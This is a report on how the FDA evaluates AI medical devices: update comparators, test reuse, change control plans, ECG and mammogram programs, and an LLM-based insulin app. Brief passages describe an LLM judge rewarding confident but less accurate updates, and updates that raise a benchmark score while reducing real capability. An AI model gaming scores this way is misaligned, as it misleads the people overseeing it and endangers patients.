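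In the first simulation, the developer proposed 200 rounds of updates that alternated between losing sensitivity and losing specificity, as in the example above. Under Reset, which uses a rolling comparator, the algorithm lost about 7 points on each measure, compared with about 1 point under the policies that kept the first version as a comparator.

In the second scenario, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time. Baseline did badly because its fixed comparator, the first version, had a sensitivity of about 70%, so a version that had fallen from 80% to 75% still passed easily. Reset did best because a version that was clearly worse on both measures failed when compared with the latest one. A rolling comparator is therefore dangerous mainly when each loss is small or when a gain on another measure hides it.

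The last column shows the drawback of protection, using a simulation in which the developer proposed a version 4 points better than the current one on both measures in each of 20 rounds. BAC and BABR delayed some of these improvements, so their average sensitivity was between 1 and 2 points lower than with Reset and between 3 and 4 points lower than with Blind. The study's text puts the final program under BABR 4 points behind the one under Reset, but its table has both at 80.2%, so BABR seems to have delayed the improvements without making the final program worse. In another simulation, where a developer retrained a model as data accumulated, every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95%. But BAC averaged 82.5% along the way, compared with 92.2% for Blind, so patients examined in the meantime would have had a less accurate program under BAC.

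The study shows that a protective policy can stop drift like that in the first simulation, with moderate drawbacks. The researchers designed that simulation to cause drift, so the study doesn't show that real updates get worse as steadily. They also acknowledge that no automatic policy can control errors forever without rejecting too many good updates, and they suggest a thorough human review every couple of years.

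### When the test data or the patients change

BAC and BABR need new test data for each round, which is expensive in medicine. Developers are tempted to reuse an old test set, but they then learn something about it from each result. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of them from the FDA, simulated a developer who exploited this information. The first model was already the best possible, the test set had 100 patients, and the developer tried 50 changes. With an ordinary significance test each time, there was a 75% chance that at least one worse model passed. On average, the tests indicated that AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it) had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025.

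To solve this, the team tells the developer only whether an update passed, and divides a fixed 10% risk of error among all the tests. The simplest way to divide it is so strict that, in a second simulation with useful updates, only about 2 of up to 15 passed. The team's best method approved 5.5 on average, and the final AUC was 0.80 instead of 0.75. This method requires the developer to describe in advance how they would update the model, and applies a less strict test to updates that stay close to that plan.

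Changes in the patient population are harder to handle. When Feng and her co-authors tested BAC on populations that changed over time, it worked as long as the same models stayed better than the others. When the ranking kept changing, sensitivity ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% without any updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates. The policy can also withhold a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If the population changes no faster than an assumed limit, the policy keeps the average error below that penalty plus a margin.

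Feng tested the policy on ten years of intensive-care records, using a model that predicted which patients would die in hospital. Without updates, the model's error score rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Retraining the model every three months and approving every new version gave the lowest average error, 0.075, while Feng's policy kept it at about 0.08. Approving every version worked best because this developer's updates were good, which a regulator can't know in advance. But refusing updates isn't safe either, since a model's performance can get worse even if its code stays the same.

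This also means that a tester using a fixed comparator should run it and the update on the same current patients. Suppose the first version found 90% of tumours when it was new but finds only 84% in today's patients. An update that finds 88% today is clearly an improvement, but it would fail if the baseline were the old figure with a one-point margin. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a study by FDA scientists, separates these effects with three measurements: how much the update improves results on current data, how much results shift because the data changed, and how much of what the model learned earlier is retained after the update. In the study's simulations, models learned steadily and kept earlier knowledge when the population changed gradually. When it changed quickly, adapting to new patients conflicted with maintaining performance on the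 old ones.

Even with current data, a tester can mistake the lack of a statistically significant decline for evidence of non-inferiority. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) points out that the two are different. In a test with only 50 tumours, a fall from 90% to 84% will usually not be significant, so a rule that blocks only significant declines would let it through. The paper's method checks each important subgroup and keeps the old model if the evidence is insufficient.

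Better statistics also don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every update in a series can raise a program's score on a benchmark with a time limit while reducing the number of tasks it can solve at all. For example, suppose a program can solve ten tasks, all too slowly to count, and each update makes one task fast enough but breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen from zero to five, but the program can solve only five of the ten tasks.

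### Change plans in US law

On December 29, 2022, Congress gave FDA explicit authority to approve changes to a device in advance. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, listing changes it may later make. If FDA authorises the plan, those changes don't need a new submission. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes FDA's guidance for AI software, drafted in April 2023 and completed in December 2024. A device may adapt if it follows the procedure in its plan and remains safe and effective by specifications set beforehand. Plans can also cover devices without AI. FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a draft for all types of device, mentions that makers of tests for whether a drug works against a microbe can use a plan to update the tests' cut-off values when the recognised ones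 change.

The U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4* sets two conditions for a device cleared through 510(k). The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker can't sell an unsafe or ineffective device on the promise of improving it later. After the changes, it must still be substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may also require the maker to meet performance requirements for each change and to notify users if the device doesn't work as intended.

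Under another rule, only the version that FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan may serve as a predicate for later devices. If a maker has updated its program ten times, a rival has to compare its new device with the original version rather than the tenth, which FDA may never have reviewed.

Together these provisions replace a rolling comparator with a fixed one while a plan lasts. Ten small losses under the plan cannot become the baseline for somebody else's device. This rule would not have affected the ASR hip, because it descended from a series of separately cleared devices.

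This protection is limited, though, because the fixed comparator in the law is the device's own predicate, which may be worse than the device. If the predicate finds 85% of tumours and the first version of the new program finds 90%, updates could lose most of that advantage and the program might still count as equivalent. FDA can prevent this by writing a higher figure into the plan's performance requirements, but the law doesn't require it to.

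A new clearance can also bring back the rolling comparator. A maker may submit its updated program as a new device, and if FDA clears it, that version becomes a valid predicate with its own plan. In the earlier example, a one-point margin would then allow a ten-point loss over ten clearances instead of ten updates. This is still an improvement, because clearances are slower and FDA reviews each one.

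Freezing the predicate keeps unreviewed losses out of the baseline, but it also keeps out unreviewed gains. Suppose updates raise a program's sensitivity from 90% to 95%. If the test allows a shortfall of one point, a rival with 89% sensitivity could still pass against the original version, and a hospital that switched to it from the updated program would lose six points of sensitivity.

The law does not limit how many updates a maker may try or how often it may reuse a test set, so an update can pass the maker's protocol by chance. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), FDA's guidance calls for a justified reference standard and for test data kept separate from development. This separation prevents the maker from training on the test data, but the simulations of test reuse show that pass-or-fail results alone can reveal enough about the data to make later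 results misleading.

The same paper considers makers that use a language model as a judge to score candidate updates and pick the best. FDA's guidance sets no minimum accuracy for such a judge. A judge that scores confident answers higher, for instance, could give each update a better score even as the updates sound surer and become less accurate. The paper proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change a judge has selected, even when an authorised plan already covers it.

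## AI that finds disease in heart tracings and scans where clinicians cannot

A maker can check an update against earlier versions only if someone has measured how well the first version performs. That measurement is harder to get when an AI device does something no doctor can do. The main examples are programs that look for hidden heart disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and programs that estimate a woman's future risk of breast cancer from a mammogram.

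### How a network learns to read what doctors can't

A standard ECG records the heart's voltage for about ten seconds from twelve angles. Doctors read it for rhythm problems and signs of a heart attack, but they can't tell from it how strongly the heart pumps. They normally measure that with an ultrasound scan, which gives the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. In a healthy heart it is above 50%. A patient at 40% or below is at risk of heart failure and may not have noticed anything wrong.

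Anumana, a US company, trained a neural network to tell from the ECG alone whether a patient's ejection fraction is 40% or less. According to the file that FDA published when it cleared the program, Anumana used the records of 93,722 Mayo Clinic patients who had an ECG and an ultrasound within two weeks of each other. During training, software compares the network's answer for each ECG with the ultrasound result and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Nobody has to know what a weak heart looks like on an ECG, so the network can pick up patterns that no doctor has described. Such patterns are plausible because damaged or stretched muscle conducts electricity differently, and the effect may be too slight, or too scattered across the twelve recordings, for a person to notice.

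However, nobody knows exactly what the network has learned. An ECG also contains clues to a patient's age and sex, and weak hearts are more common in older men, so a network could do fairly well without detecting weak pumping. Anumana set aside 30% of the Mayo patients for testing, but a shortcut that works for some Mayo patients will probably work for the others too, so the program also needed a test at other hospitals.

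Clairity, another US company, trained its network on mammograms from 22 sites. It labelled each by whether a biopsy found breast cancer within the next five years, an outcome not yet known when the mammogram was taken. Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), a news release, describes the program as finding patterns that "may not be visible to the human eye". Radiologists recognise dense tissue as a risk factor, but they can't give a woman's five-year risk as a percentage by looking at her mammogram.

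### Measuring accuracy without a human baseline

For these tasks, makers replace the human comparator with a reference standard and, usually, a performance goal. Details of the four devices below come from FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, FDA's file on Anumana's program, Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-AF* and Innolitics' *Allix5*. FDA reviewed Clairity Breast under the name Allix5.

| | Viz HCM | Anumana's low ejection fraction program | Tempus ECG-AF | Clairity Breast |
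|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | De Novo, 2023 | 510(k), September 2023 | 510(k), June 2024 | De Novo, May 2025 |
| Predicate | None | Viz HCM | Viz HCM | None |
| What it looks for | Thickened heart muscle now | Weak pumping now | Atrial fibrillation within 12 months | Breast cancer within 5 years |
| Reference standard | A cardiologist's review of records and images | Ultrasound within 30 days | Diagnosis in the patient's records | Biopsy, or later mammograms |
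| Test data | 3,196 ECGs, 3 hospitals | 13,960 patients, 4 health systems | 4,017 patients, 3 sites | 77,511 mammograms, 5 sites |
| Goal set in advance | None published | 80% for sensitivity and for specificity | Not published | AUC above 0.64 |
| Result | Sensitivity 68.4%, specificity 99.1% | Sensitivity 84.5%, specificity 83.6% | Sensitivity 31%, specificity 92% | AUC 0.70 |

As before, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. AUC measures how well the program ranks people with the disease above people without it.

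Ultrasound is a good reference standard for Anumana's program because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the ECG. But two ultrasound readings of the same heart can differ by several points, so a patient with a true ejection fraction of 41% may count as diseased. Anumana also had to test the program only on patients who had an ultrasound, which doctors usually order because they suspect something. The program rejected another 2,040 of the original 16,000 records for poor quality. It would do the same in a clinic, and those patients would get no answer.

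Viz HCM, made by Viz.ai, looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, in ECGs. Its reference standard was weaker. One cardiologist reviewed each patient's chart and any images, and a second checked only 60 of the 3,196 cases. A patient could count as healthy because the chart didn't mention HCM. Since doctors often miss HCM, some of the program's "false" alarms may have been right. FDA also reports that the cardiologists confirmed the disease by the Cornell or Sokolow-Lyon criteria, which use ECG voltages to identify thick heart muscle. If they relied on those criteria, the reference standard was partly based on the same kind of data the program reads, and agreement between the two would be weaker evidence that the program is accurate.

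Another problem is that the test used hospital diagnosis codes to identify patients with HCM, so doctors had already found their disease. The program is supposed to find patients whom doctors have missed, and those patients' ECGs may be harder to read.

### Why most alarms can be false

A doctor who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that her patient has the disease. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really have it. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends heavily on how common the disease is:

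PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the Viz HCM test, the program flagged 199 of the 291 ECGs from patients with HCM and 25 of the 2,905 from patients without it, so 89% of its alarms were correct. But Viz.ai had deliberately included many patients with HCM, about 9% of the total, while FDA assumed that about 0.2% of patients would have it in practice.

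Suppose hospitals run the program on 100,000 patients, of whom 200 have HCM. The program flags 137 of them and misses 63. Of the 99,800 who don't have it, the program flags 25 in every 2,905, which comes to 859. Only 137 of the 996 alarms, or about 14%, are correct, even though the program's specificity is above 99%.

The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the disease, looks much better at 99.9%, as it always does for a rare disease. A program that never flagged anyone would score 99.8%.

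FDA accepted the false alarms because HCM is hard to diagnose and the follow-up tests carry little risk. This seems reasonable, since doctors would have to scan about 500 people to find one with HCM without the program, but only about seven of the patients it flags. The program would still miss nearly a third of the patients with HCM, so FDA requires a warning that the lack of an alarm doesn't rule the disease out.

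### How to set a goal

FDA's special controls for Viz HCM's category require makers to justify their performance goals "in the context of risks associated with follow-up testing". They could do this by deciding how many needless tests are worth one correct diagnosis. Suppose doctors would accept up to 20 needless ultrasounds to find one hidden case of HCM. To find 137 cases, they would accept 2,740 false alarms among 99,800 healthy people, or 2.7%. The specificity goal would then be about 97.3%, which Viz HCM would meet.

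The same exchange rate leads to a very different result for low ejection fraction, which 7.9% of the patients in Anumana's test had. Giving every patient an ultrasound would mean about 12 needless scans for each case found, which is within the limit of 20. No specificity goal would be necessary, though a hospital might still want one to save money. There is therefore no reason to expect a single figure such as 80% to suit different diseases. Yet Anumana used 80% for both measures, as Aidoc did for bleeds and lung clots, and Anumana's public summary doesn't explain why.

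Anumana also didn't report how the program compares with cheap alternatives to an ultrasound. Doctors can already order a blood test for a hormone that strained hearts release, and many would like to know whether the program does better. The program can be compared with that test even though no person can do this task with an ECG.

Like those for triage software, the special controls also cover subgroups and labelling. In addition, the maker must test whether users misread the program's output, and must use real-world data from at least three "geographically diverse sites" that supplied no training data. Viz HCM barely meets the requirement for diverse sites. Two of its three hospitals were in the Boston area and the third was in nearby Salem. Even among hospitals this close together, its sensitivity ranged from 74% and 70% at the Boston hospitals to 58% in Salem.

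### What Viz HCM became a predicate for

FDA cleared Anumana's program on September 28, 2023, with Viz HCM as its predicate. Viz HCM detects thick heart muscle and Anumana's program detects weak pumping, but Anumana described them as similar because each identifies a single heart condition. Part of Anumana's published comparison appears to describe some other device. It lists blood pressure and oxygen readings from a patient monitor among Viz HCM's inputs, although Viz HCM analyses only ECGs, according to FDA's own summary. The mistake probably did no harm, because the real evidence for Anumana's program was its test on 13,960 patients.

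Anumana's program then became a predicate itself. FDA's *ECG-AI LEF 12-Lead Algorithm 510(k) Summary*, from July 2025, reports that Anumana compared an updated version with the original and supplied software and labelling checks but no new patient data. The update mainly made the program work with more ECG machines. The program's predetermined change control plan allows a later version only if sensitivity and specificity are both at least as high as in the previous version and one of them has improved, which makes the previous version a rolling comparator with a margin of zero. However, only 20% of the test data has to be new each time, so a version could still pass by luck.

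Two more diseases followed in 2026, both with the 2025 version as the predicate:

| FDA clearance | Disease | Goal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Low ejection fraction | 80% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| March 2026 | Pulmonary hypertension | Set for predictive values, figures not published | 73.0% | 74.4% |
| April 2026 | Cardiac amyloidosis | 75% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 78.9% | 91.2% |

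Pulmonary hypertension is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and cardiac amyloidosis is a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart. The pulmonary hypertension program would have missed the 80% goals that Anumana set in 2023, and the amyloidosis program would have missed the one for sensitivity. Standards may not have slipped, since some diseases show up less clearly on an ECG than others and a less accurate program may still be useful. But if each maker picks a figure its own program will reach, performance goals can drift just as comparators can. FDA's public files on pulmonary hypertension and Innolitics's on amyloidosis don't give the reasons for the change.

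The pulmonary hypertension test also shows how much the results depend on the reference standard. The most direct measurement is the pressure inside the heart, which doctors take with a thin tube called a catheter. Anumana used an ultrasound estimate for patients without that measurement. The program had a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 75.8% against the ultrasound, compared with 71.1% and 67.3% against the catheter. Doctors send different patients for each test, so the ultrasound isn't necessarily the easier standard. Still, the program would have looked considerably better if Anumana had used only ultrasound. Anumana expects 4.36% of adults with breathlessness to have the disease, and at that rate only 11.5% of alarms would be correct.

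FDA's category for Viz HCM now covers seven diseases and 12 devices, according to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*. A second program for pulmonary hypertension, from Tempus, joined the category on August 21, 2026, according to FDA's database.

### From present disease to future disease

Viz HCM looks for disease the patient has now, but Tempus named it as the predicate for a device that predicts disease. That device, ECG-AF, looks for signs that a patient aged 65 or over will have atrial fibrillation within 12 months. Tempus described the two devices' intended use as the same and their indications as similar, and FDA agreed.

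It isn't clear that the program fits the category. FDA's definition excludes software that identifies or detects arrhythmias, which include atrial fibrillation. Presumably predicting an arrhythmia doesn't count as detecting it. But atrial fibrillation often comes and goes, and Tempus says the program is meant to find patients who may have it undiagnosed. Some of the "future" cases were probably already present when the patient had the ECG. In that case the program differs less from Viz HCM than it seems to, but it also comes closer to detecting an arrhythmia.

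Reviewers checked each patient's records for a diagnosis during the following year, so the reference standard can't distinguish patients with unnoticed atrial fibrillation from healthy ones. In Innolitics' copy of the results, 6% of patients received a diagnosis within the year. Out of 1,000 patients, the program would flag about 19 of the 60 who go on to be diagnosed and about 75 of the other 940. A flagged patient has roughly a one-in-five chance of a diagnosis, about three times the average. An unflagged patient's chance is 5%, only slightly below the 6% average.

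FDA took a different approach to mammograms. It had cleared several programs that look for existing breast cancer, but it used De Novo classification to create a new category for Clairity's program, which predicts a woman's risk of developing it. FDA's order of May 30, 2025 sets special controls suited to prediction. The maker must justify its reference standard and performance goals, and check calibration as well as AUC. A program is well calibrated if, for example, cancer develops in about 3% of the women it rates at 3% risk. The maker must also monitor the program after sale and tell users how well it is currently performing.

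Viz HCM's special controls, which also apply to Tempus, require neither calibration nor monitoring after sale. Tempus's program uses an uncalibrated score internally and reports only "increased risk" or "no increased risk", so calibration matters less for it, but monitoring would be just as useful. The two predictive programs have different obligations partly because only one had a predicate.

So far no rival has built on Clairity's program. It was still the only device in its category in June 2026, according to Innolitics.

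### What Clairity's test measured

Clairity did have an earlier technology to compare with. Doctors estimate breast cancer risk with formulas such as the Gail and Tyrer-Cuzick models, which use a woman's answers to questions about her family history, for instance. Clairity based its goal, an AUC of 0.64, on the published AUCs of such models. This comparison was indirect and rather loose, since AUC also depends on which women are in the study. Running the older models on the same women would have allowed a direct comparison.

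The time between a mammogram and the outcome makes the reference standard hard to establish. Some women don't complete five years of screening, and a tumour may have been growing for some time before a biopsy finds it. For each woman who stopped coming, Clairity used what was known about the timing to estimate a probability of cancer, rather than counting her as healthy.

Some of the cancers were already present when the mammogram was taken. Of the 1,723 mammograms that counted as positive, 439 came from women whose radiologist had flagged the same mammogram and who had a biopsy-proven cancer within 90 days. Without these, the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.66. The lower figure is more relevant, because a woman who already has cancer needs treatment, not a risk estimate. It still narrowly met the goal of 0.64. With current cancers excluded, the AUC was 0.63 for Black women (95% confidence interval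 0.59 to 0.66) and 0.68 for white women. FDA had hoped for an improvement for Black women, because the older models do worse for them. In its list of benefits, FDA cites the results that include current cancers, where the AUC for Black women was 0.67.

Calibration was also uneven. Excluding current cancers, the tenth of mammograms with the highest scores had an average predicted risk of 8.65% but an actual risk of 5.73%. FDA thought this overestimate would seldom change a woman's care, since doctors already recommend extra measures at much lower risks, but it required a caution on scores above 5%. In the same analysis, Clairity showed acceptable calibration for white women but not for Black, Asian or Hispanic women, or for any of the three age groups. The smaller groups may simply have had too few cancers to tell.

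Doctors are already acting on such scores. AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines* reports that the 2026 guidelines of a US network of cancer centres treat a five-year risk of 1.7% or more, based on AI analysis of a mammogram, as increased. The guidelines link this level of risk to extra imaging and steps to reduce risk. Judging by the average scores in Clairity's study, at least six in ten mammograms would exceed the threshold. The 1.7% threshold was in use for the older models before Clairity's program existed, so an existing cut-off is being applied to a new device that has no predicate.

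### IDx-DR and human graders

IDx-DR, by contrast, does a task that people can also do. It examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. FDA authorised it through De Novo classification in 2018. The reference standard was a majority vote of three experienced graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin. According to Innolitics, the graders had better material than the program, including wider photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina.

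The trial recruited 900 patients at primary care clinics, whereas tests of the four newer devices used stored records. According to the University of Iowa (2018), 819 patients had complete results. The program found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Both rates exceeded the goals set in advance, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity, about 82%, was below the goal.

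The trial used the graders' readings as the correct answers, not as a baseline. Nobody measured how often an ordinary eye doctor would have missed the disease, so the trial can't show whether IDx-DR is safer than one. No program can outscore an expert panel whose readings define the correct answers, but one tested against an independent outcome, such as a later biopsy, could in principle prove better than every expert.

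IDx-DR also became a predicate, but for the same task. Innolitics shows that IDx-DR's maker relied on the 2018 trial to get a later version cleared, and Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes a 2022 version that the maker retested on data from that trial. This gives a fixed comparator on the same patients, but it reuses the test data. The maker of a rival device in the same category set its own goals. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists them as 82% for sensitivity, which is lower than IDx-DR's goal, and 87% for specificity, which is higher. AEYE-DS exceeded both, with 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

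### Whether patients benefit

As with triage software, accuracy figures don't show whether patients benefit. To find out, researchers can randomly assign doctors or patients to care with or without the program. A trial also removes the need to weigh missed disease against false alarms, which is a problem when the baseline is "no system". If the trial counts deaths, for example, the total reflects both the deaths the program prevented and any it caused.

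The best-known trial of an ECG program for low ejection fraction took place at the Mayo Clinic, the source of Anumana's training data. In *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Electrocardiograms for Identification of Patients with Low Ejection Fraction* (2021), Yao, Rushlow and colleagues randomised 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to see the program's results or not. Within 90 days, doctors diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients whose teams saw the results and 1.6% of the others, a difference of about five diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Among patients whom the program flagged, 49.6% had an ultrasound if their team saw the result, compared with 38.1% if it didn't.

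This trial shows that the program changes what doctors find. Some of those patients probably benefited, because effective drugs exist for a weak heart, but the trial didn't measure whether they lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

*AI-Enabled Electrocardiography Alert Intervention and All-Cause Mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Taiwan that measured deaths. The trial tested a program that uses an ECG to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying. Doctors received warnings about high-risk patients in one group but not the other. Among the 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The benefit was mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care. The researchers couldn't fully explain how the warnings saved lives, and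 the upper end of the interval is close to no effect. If the result holds up, it is better evidence for the program than any sensitivity figure, and the trial required neither a predicate nor a human reader as a baseline. The result is not evidence for other programs that read ECGs.

In *AI-Based Selection for Supplemental MRI in Population-Based Breast Cancer Screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a different program from Clairity's to select Swedish women whose mammograms had looked normal, then randomised them to have an MRI scan or not. The first 559 scans found 36 cancers, a high yield for women with clear mammograms. These cancers were already present, so the result is little evidence that the program can predict risk over five years. It also doesn't establish that finding the cancers early saved lives, since some might have grown too slowly to cause harm.

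Atrial fibrillation is the hardest case because doctors disagree about whether screening for it does more good than harm. Patients who have it often take blood thinners, which prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding. Tempus therefore tells doctors on its label not to start treatment based on the program's result alone. The benefit of a flag then depends on the heart monitoring that follows, and on how many of the patients it identifies would have had a stroke.

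## A language model cleared against an insulin dose calculator

When only part of a system is new, its maker can separate out that part and name a predicate for the rest. UpDoc, a California start-up, has an app that talks to people with diabetes about their insulin. The FDA cleared it through 510(k) on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the submission. UpDoc (2026) announced it on June 25 as the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing large language model, a text-trained program that can hold a conversation. The predicate was the d-Nav System, an insulin dose calculator that doesn't converse.

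The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* that "first" is the company's own description. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) left open whether UpDoc meant the December clearance or a newer one that FDA had not yet published. McGuireWoods and another law firm, Steptoe, take it to be the December one.

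### How the app divides the work

Doctors usually find the right insulin dose by adjusting it in small steps, a process called titration. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can push it dangerously low. Many patients have their dose adjusted only at clinic visits, every three to six months. UpDoc's app adjusts it between visits.

The system works in three stages, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. First, a doctor or other trained provider enters a plan on a website. The plan covers the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about high or low readings and symptoms. The patient then reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, speaking or chatting, or lets a glucose meter send the readings. Finally, cloud software computes the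 next instruction from the plan. This software consists of a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, and a "Clinical Service", which presumably does the computing.

Suppose the plan is to add two units if the average morning reading over three days is above 130. A patient reports 150, 160 and 155, so the fixed rule adds two units and the app tells her the new dose. The same readings under the same plan always lead to the same dose. According to UpDoc's supporters, the language model handles the conversation and plays no part in calculating the dose.

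The words "language model" don't appear in FDA's summary or in the one UpDoc wrote for its submission. Innolitics cites a 2024 press report that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, but FDA's public record doesn't identify any model, its version or its instructions. FDA's unpublished file may cover all of this, but outsiders can't tell what the reviewers saw or how they assessed it.

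### What FDA compared

FDA's comparison lists one difference between the two devices, the insulin products they support, and adds below it that UpDoc has a predetermined change control plan. UpDoc's own summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, lists many more:

| | d-Nav | UpDoc | A difference in FDA's comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin products | 11 | 14 | Yes |
| Change control plan | No | Yes | Yes |
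| How patients enter data | Keypad or linked meter | Keypad, voice, chat or linked meter | No |
| Symptoms | Not recorded | Can change the dose or lock the app | No |
| Advice besides the dose | None | Eat something sweet, call the doctor, seek care | No |
| Dose increases | At most weekly | Every 3 to 10 days, as the doctor decides | No |
| Limit on each change | 20%, or 30% for some increases | 20%, unless the doctor sets another limit | No |

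FDA knew about the voice and chat functions, because the indications for use it cleared include them. It marked the two devices as having the same intended use, although d-Nav "calculates the next dose of insulin" and UpDoc provides "medication management", which sounds broader.

UpDoc could compare its device to d-Nav because the language model does not calculate the dose. Both devices calculate it by applying a rule to blood sugar readings, so UpDoc could argue that the calculation raised only familiar questions. If a language model had chosen the dose, reviewers would have had to ask how often it picks one that no rule would produce. That question did not apply to d-Nav, so the comparison could have failed at point 4 of FDA's flowchart, which excludes technology that raises different questions of safety.

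Even the dosing rules differ, though. If a patient on 20 units had her dose raised by 20% at every opportunity, after three weeks she would be on about 35 units with weekly increases and 72 with increases every three days, unless the maximum dose stopped them earlier. A sensible doctor wouldn't write such a plan, but UpDoc leaves more of these limits to the doctor than d-Nav does. D-Nav's record is therefore a baseline for this type of calculation, not for every plan a doctor might enter.

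Both devices fall under a regulation called "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which was written for devices that calculate normal lung-function values from equations. Innolitics points out that, unlike many newer categories, the regulation has no detailed list of special controls. FDA's category for triage software requires makers to test accuracy and describe likely failures, but the lung-calculator regulation has no comparable requirements for a device that listens and talks.

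### The predicates behind d-Nav

D-Nav's line of predicates goes back to software that only clinicians used:

| Cleared | Device | User | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | TRxF Intelligent Dosing System | Trained clinicians | Next dose of any drug |
| November 2008 | My Insulin Doser | Patients at home | Next dose of insulin |
| February 2019 | d-Nav | Patients, on a phone | Next dose under four types of insulin plan |
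| December 2025 | UpDoc | Patients, by typing, voice or chat | Next dose under the doctor's own rule |

The 2001 device also had a predicate, a dose calculator from RetinaLabs.com, apparently for a light-activated eye treatment. According to FDA's file, the 2001 software was "not a substitute for clinical reasoning", and clinicians had to consider the patient's full condition before choosing a dose.

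My Insulin Doser gave the same algorithm to patients. In Innolitics' *INTELLIGENT DOSING SYSTEM FOR INSULIN-MY INSULIN DOSER*, its maker lists "the only modifications" as the restriction to a single patient and to insulin. The document's comparison table shows a larger change, from use by health professionals in a clinic to use by patients at home. The maker tested whether 55 people could understand the instructions and described a study in nursing homes, but didn't give the study's results.

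Innolitics' *d-Nav System* shows how the next maker, Hygieia, handled its own changes. Some calculations had moved to the cloud, so a patient might be offline when her dose needed changing. Hygieia replied that a new dose wouldn't apply until about 24 hours later, and the phone would almost always have reconnected by then. It called the linked glucose meter a convenience that raised no new safety concern. The app could also send patients new doses "without concurrence from the prescriber".

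So between 2001 and 2019, the clinician's check on each dose disappeared through a series of comparisons, each of which the new device passed. The baseline drifted in what the devices do, but not clearly in how safe they are. Hygieia made one rule stricter by allowing dose increases only weekly, where My Insulin Doser had allowed them daily. Software that corrects the dose every week may also be better for a patient whose dose would otherwise be wrong for months between visits. None of the published summaries gives a rate of dosing errors or low blood sugar, so we can't tell from them whether the devices became safer or more dangerous.

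### What a dose calculator cannot be a baseline for

Roughly, harm from the app can come from three places:

h(UpDoc) = h(rule) + h(input) + h(reply)

The first term is harm from the dosing rule when it has the right facts. The second is harm from wrong or missing facts, and the third is harm from anything else the app tells the patient. D-Nav provides a baseline for the first term and for part of the second, since people also mistype numbers. It provides none for the third because it doesn't answer questions. Innolitics similarly says that with fixed dosing rules, the main worry is whether the model will "extract and route the right facts".

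The app may mishear a reading. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the fixed rule will use the wrong number. With a target of 80 to 130, a reading that called for no change will then count towards an increase. If the app mishears one reading in 200 and the patient reports one a day, she has an 84% chance of at least one misheard reading within a year. Most such errors would be harmless, especially if the rule averages several readings. Repeated errors are worse. If the app regularly mishears a patient's accent and records readings that are too high, averaging won't help, and the dose can keep rising towards the maximum.

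If a patient reports a symptom that her plan doesn't cover, UpDoc's app locks and tells her to seek medical attention. This is cautious, but it works only if the app recognises the symptom. A patient might mention feeling "a bit shaky" before breakfast, a possible sign of low blood sugar, and the app could treat it as small talk. D-Nav, UpDoc's predicate, doesn't record symptoms, so UpDoc could miss many and still do better on this point. But while a d-Nav user knows that she hasn't told anyone, an UpDoc user may think she has reported the problem and decide not to call her doctor.

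Unsafe reassurance is a risk with no counterpart in d-Nav. A patient might ask UpDoc whether she can skip tonight's dose, or whether her chest pain matters. According to UpDoc's summary, all instructions are based on the doctor's plan, but a conversation can contain more than instructions. The public documents don't explain whether the model writes its own replies or chooses from approved ones, and the risk depends heavily on which it does.

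### What UpDoc tested

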